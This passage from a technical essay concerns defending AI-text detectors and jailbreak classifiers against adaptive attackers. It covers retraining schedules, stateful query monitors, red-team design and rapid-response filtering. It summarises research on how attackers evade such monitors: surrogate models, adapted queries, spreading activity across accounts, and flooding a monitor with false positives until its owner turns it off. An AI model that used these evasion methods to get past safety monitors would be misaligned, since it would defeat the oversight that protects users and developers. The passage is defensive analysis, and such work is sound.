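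A trained attacker can go from no successes to many without an intermediate stage that would show up in a test. Yin and colleagues' attacker never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna when they trained it directly on that model, but after training on less robust models, it usually succeeded within ten attempts. Running the first test for longer would have lowered the 3/T limit and made it more misleading.

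Testers may also differ from real attackers. Experts outside Anthropic's paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade that nobody in the program had found, and most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested had looked secure until someone designed attacks for them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends giving a red team about the resources of a novice attacker and letting it work for long periods, search the internet for existing jailbreaks and buy them. Including purchased jailbreaks helps estimate the second date as well as the first, since a jailbreak that the red team can buy is available to others.

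### How often to retrain

Suppose an attacker takes B days to break each version of a detector, and the owner retrains it every R days. If each retraining sends the attacker back to the start, the detector works for the first B days of every interval and fails for the rest. The exposed share of time is

1 − B/R

or zero if B is longer than R. With a time to break of 5 days and monthly retraining, the detector is exposed 83% of the time.

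| Time to break | Retrained weekly | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 days | 29% | 83% | 94% |
| 21 days | 0% | 30% | 77% |

Retraining helps little unless the interval between retrainings is close to the time to break. An attacker with a good surrogate needs only a day, so even weekly retraining leaves the detector exposed most of the time. An owner who retrains monthly would reduce exposure more by lengthening the time to break from 5 days to 21 than by retraining every two weeks, which would still leave the detector exposed 64% of the time.

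An owner who notices evasion can retrain in response instead of on a schedule. If the detector holds for B days and the owner then takes D days to notice the break and deploy a fix, the exposed share is D/(B + D). When B is 5 and D is 2, that is 29%, the same as with weekly retraining, but the owner doesn't have to retrain while the detector still works.

The formula assumes that each update makes the attacker start over, which favors the defender. Without further training, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark nearly as often after an update as before. If an attacker keeps enough from the previous version to need only a fifth of the original time, a 5-day break becomes a 1-day break, and a detector retrained monthly is exposed 97% of the time. But the formula also assumes that someone attacks every new version immediately, so an owner with few determined attackers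 will do better than it predicts.

Exposure matters more when the harm happens quickly or can't be undone. A university can run an improved detector on last term's essays, but a company can't undo an intrusion by recognizing the malware a month later. The safety case treats a one-month response to a jailbreak as too slow if an attacker can cause large-scale harm within days, but as possibly fast enough if a novice needs months. It also covers a sudden, complete failure that the developer can't fix but can respond to by restricting access to the model. A university could similarly stop acting on the detector's flags.

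### Returning flags instead of scores

Hiding the scores slows DPO most when a detector is accurate. In the table of queries above, it multiplies the attacker's time by about 24 at a 2% miss rate but by little more than 2 at a 30% miss rate. Nicks and colleagues note that hiding the scores also reduces the variety of score differences in the training data, though it hides the detector's confidence from honest users too.

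An attacker can still break a detector that returns only flags. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes the automated search that got past Constitutional Classifiers using only one piece of information per query, whether the classifier flagged it. The search triggered many flags, so its developers recommend monitoring queries in batches. Returning only flags therefore works best when combined with this kind of monitoring.

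### Limiting and linking accounts

A limit on each account does little if attackers can open more. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) was an early proposal to detect attacks on image classifiers from the history of queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested a version that kept a separate history for each account and banned suspicious accounts. Six standard attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts. Nicks and colleagues considered admitting only trusted users, which would make each extra account harder to get.

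Linking activity across accounts is better supported by evidence. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar conversations from all users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. It caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that looked at one conversation at a time, and it added almost no delay for 99% of traffic.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Attacks caught, single-conversation monitor | Attacks caught, linked monitor | Benign conversations refused by the linked monitor |
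|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | 55% | 66% | 1.5% |

The single-conversation monitor refused similar shares of benign conversations. Both monitors caught fewer attacks as benign traffic grew, and a large service would have far more than 100 benign conversations for each attack. Refusing 1.5% of benign conversations is also about 30 times the rate Anthropic reported for its final classifier, although Anthropic counted queries rather than conversations.

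Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, using more than 1,100 user IDs and full knowledge of how it worked. They found ways to scatter related activity and delay a review, so the researchers changed the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack under different IDs. People developing an evader might leave similar traces, but Brown and colleagues caution that an attacker who works hard to disguise their activity can still complete part of a task.

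### Spotting an attack in the pattern of queries

Attackers usually search for a successful attack by making many small changes to one input. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that uses this pattern to protect image classifiers. The system stores a compact fingerprint of each image and rejects new images whose fingerprints overlap too much with an earlier one. It compares images from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help. In most cases it detected an attack after two to six queries, though the attacks normally took thousands, and none succeeded when it rejected the queries it caught. The owner clears the stored fingerprints every day or two to save space.

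Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the system's rejections to learn how different the queries had to be to avoid rejection. Their best adapted attacks raised the success rate from about 0% to nearly 100% against Blacklight and three similar defenses. The extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18. When they made Blacklight stricter, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In a small test on text, Blacklight completely stopped an attack that replaces words with synonyms, but an adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time.

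Defenders have since improved their methods. *AdvQDet* (2024) confirms that adapted attacks defeat Blacklight and reports a detector that catches them within three queries on average, with no successful attacks. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and analyzes the resulting network, which also works well against adapted attacks. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a second signal, the way the classifier's outputs change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so the outputs follow a pattern that is absent for similar but innocent images, such as frames from a security camera. Their system caught up to 100% of attacks, with false-positive rates of up to 6%.

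False positives are a recurring problem in this work. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a stateful defense can detect and analyzes the trade-off with false positives. The problem may be worse for language than for images, because many honest users ask similar questions.

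The earlier cycle repeats in the newest test on language models, in which Sabolić, Basani and colleagues combined a classifier with a monitor that groups similar queries (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, 2026).

| Defense | First automated attack | Second automated attack | Benign queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 77% | 80% | 0.35% |
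| Classifier with grouping | 0% | 9% | 3.5% |
| Classifier with grouping, adapted attacks | 97% to 100% | 100% | – |

An attacker who sends only 0.1% of the traffic could also roughly double the share of benign queries the monitor blocks, which might persuade its owner to switch it off. Sabolić and colleagues built their defenses from general-purpose models, so a specially trained monitor might do better. They still consider the approach promising, and it stops an attacker who hasn't prepared for it.

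None of these studies tested the queries that preference training produces, which may look quite different. Nicks and colleagues used each opening for only one pair, so a monitor would see thousands of unrelated pairs, and the two texts in each would share only their eight-token opening. They could also collect all the scores before training began, which removes the pattern over time that Lee and colleagues look for. GRPO queries should be easier to notice. Ranganath and Ramesh's model rewrote each text 24 times, and the rewrites became less suspicious as training went on. A student who checks successive drafts of one essay would produce a similar pattern, but the model did this with 10,000 essays.

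### Private detectors and pooled judgments

A detector's owner can keep a second detector private and use it to check what the public one passes. Outsiders never see the private detector's scores, so they cannot train on them. If the two detectors start to disagree more often, that may be the earliest sign that someone has broken the public one, and may help the owner notice sooner.

A second detector's protection depends on how the owner uses it. If its verdict affects the answer that users see, an attacker can treat the pair as a single detector. Feng and colleagues attacked Blacklight combined with a similar defense and succeeded 63% to 95% of the time. The owner reveals less to an attacker by delaying any action or having a person review the cases first.

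The second detector should also work differently from the first, because attacks that evade one detector carry over to similar ones. Even then, an attacker can build a surrogate for a component they can't query. Sabolić and colleagues' attacks still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker guessed wrong about which model the defender used to measure similarity. Keeping a detector private delays evasion by an unknown amount of time, which the owner can only estimate by attacking the detector.

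The experiments on pooled documents showed that judging many documents together improves detection when they all come from one source. An evader that gets a single essay past a detector may still be caught when a whole term's essays are judged together, so an owner who pools documents should estimate how long the pooled decision will take to break.

### Rapid retraining from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose that developers accept that attackers will find jailbreaks and focus on blocking each one quickly. In their best method, a language model takes one observed jailbreak and writes up to 1,000 similar ones for other harmful requests. The developer then trains an input filter on these jailbreaks and on ordinary queries.

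The tests covered six jailbreak strategies and three models. After one example of each strategy, the method cut the jailbreaks' success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for modified versions. The average success rate was 12% without generated examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. The filter refused only slightly more ordinary queries than before.

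Peng and colleagues say that for this to work in practice, the developer has to find the jailbreak before attackers do much with it and deploy the fix promptly, and the misuse has to be of a kind where a single failure does limited damage. They also warn that an attacker who knew the method might design around it, but they didn't test this.

Successful evasions of AI-text detectors are particularly hard to find. The method assumes that a developer can recognize harmful answers afterwards, but a university that accepts an essay as human-written seldom learns whether AI wrote it. The detector's owner can get examples by training evaders in-house or downloading released ones, though these may not resemble what students are using.

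Later results from larger retraining efforts are mixed. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 much more resistant to its own attacker, but outside researchers still got past two versions of the model. Cao and colleagues' retrained image detector remained weak on pictures from the FLUX family. These projects measured how well the new versions resisted attacks, but not how many days an attacker needed to adapt to them, which the exposure formula requires.

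### What to measure before launch

An owner can collect most of the inputs to these estimates in advance:

- the miss rate, at the threshold that will be in use, on output from an evader trained against the detector, and the number of queries this took
- the same miss rate for an evader trained only on the most similar public detector
- the number of queries a day that one person can obtain by opening accounts, and what each account costs
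- the hours of testing without a break, the longest effort by a single tester, and whether any tester trained a model
- how much an evader's success falls after one retraining, and how long it takes to recover
- the days needed to notice an evader planted in real traffic and deploy a fix
- the false-positive rate of any monitor for query patterns, measured on real customers

The first two matter most because they show whether the query limit protects anything. The safety case recommends practicing the response in drills, which is the most direct way to measure how long a fix takes.

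Published cases are a biased guide to how soon a detector will be broken. Researchers who fail to break a detector seldom publish the attempt, so the record makes detectors look easier to break than they are. People who break a detector and profit from it also keep quiet, so some detectors that appear intact may already have been broken. These biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A published break shows that one team could evade one detector with the stated resources, but the lack of a published break is very weak evidence that a detector is secure if few researchers have tried to attack it.
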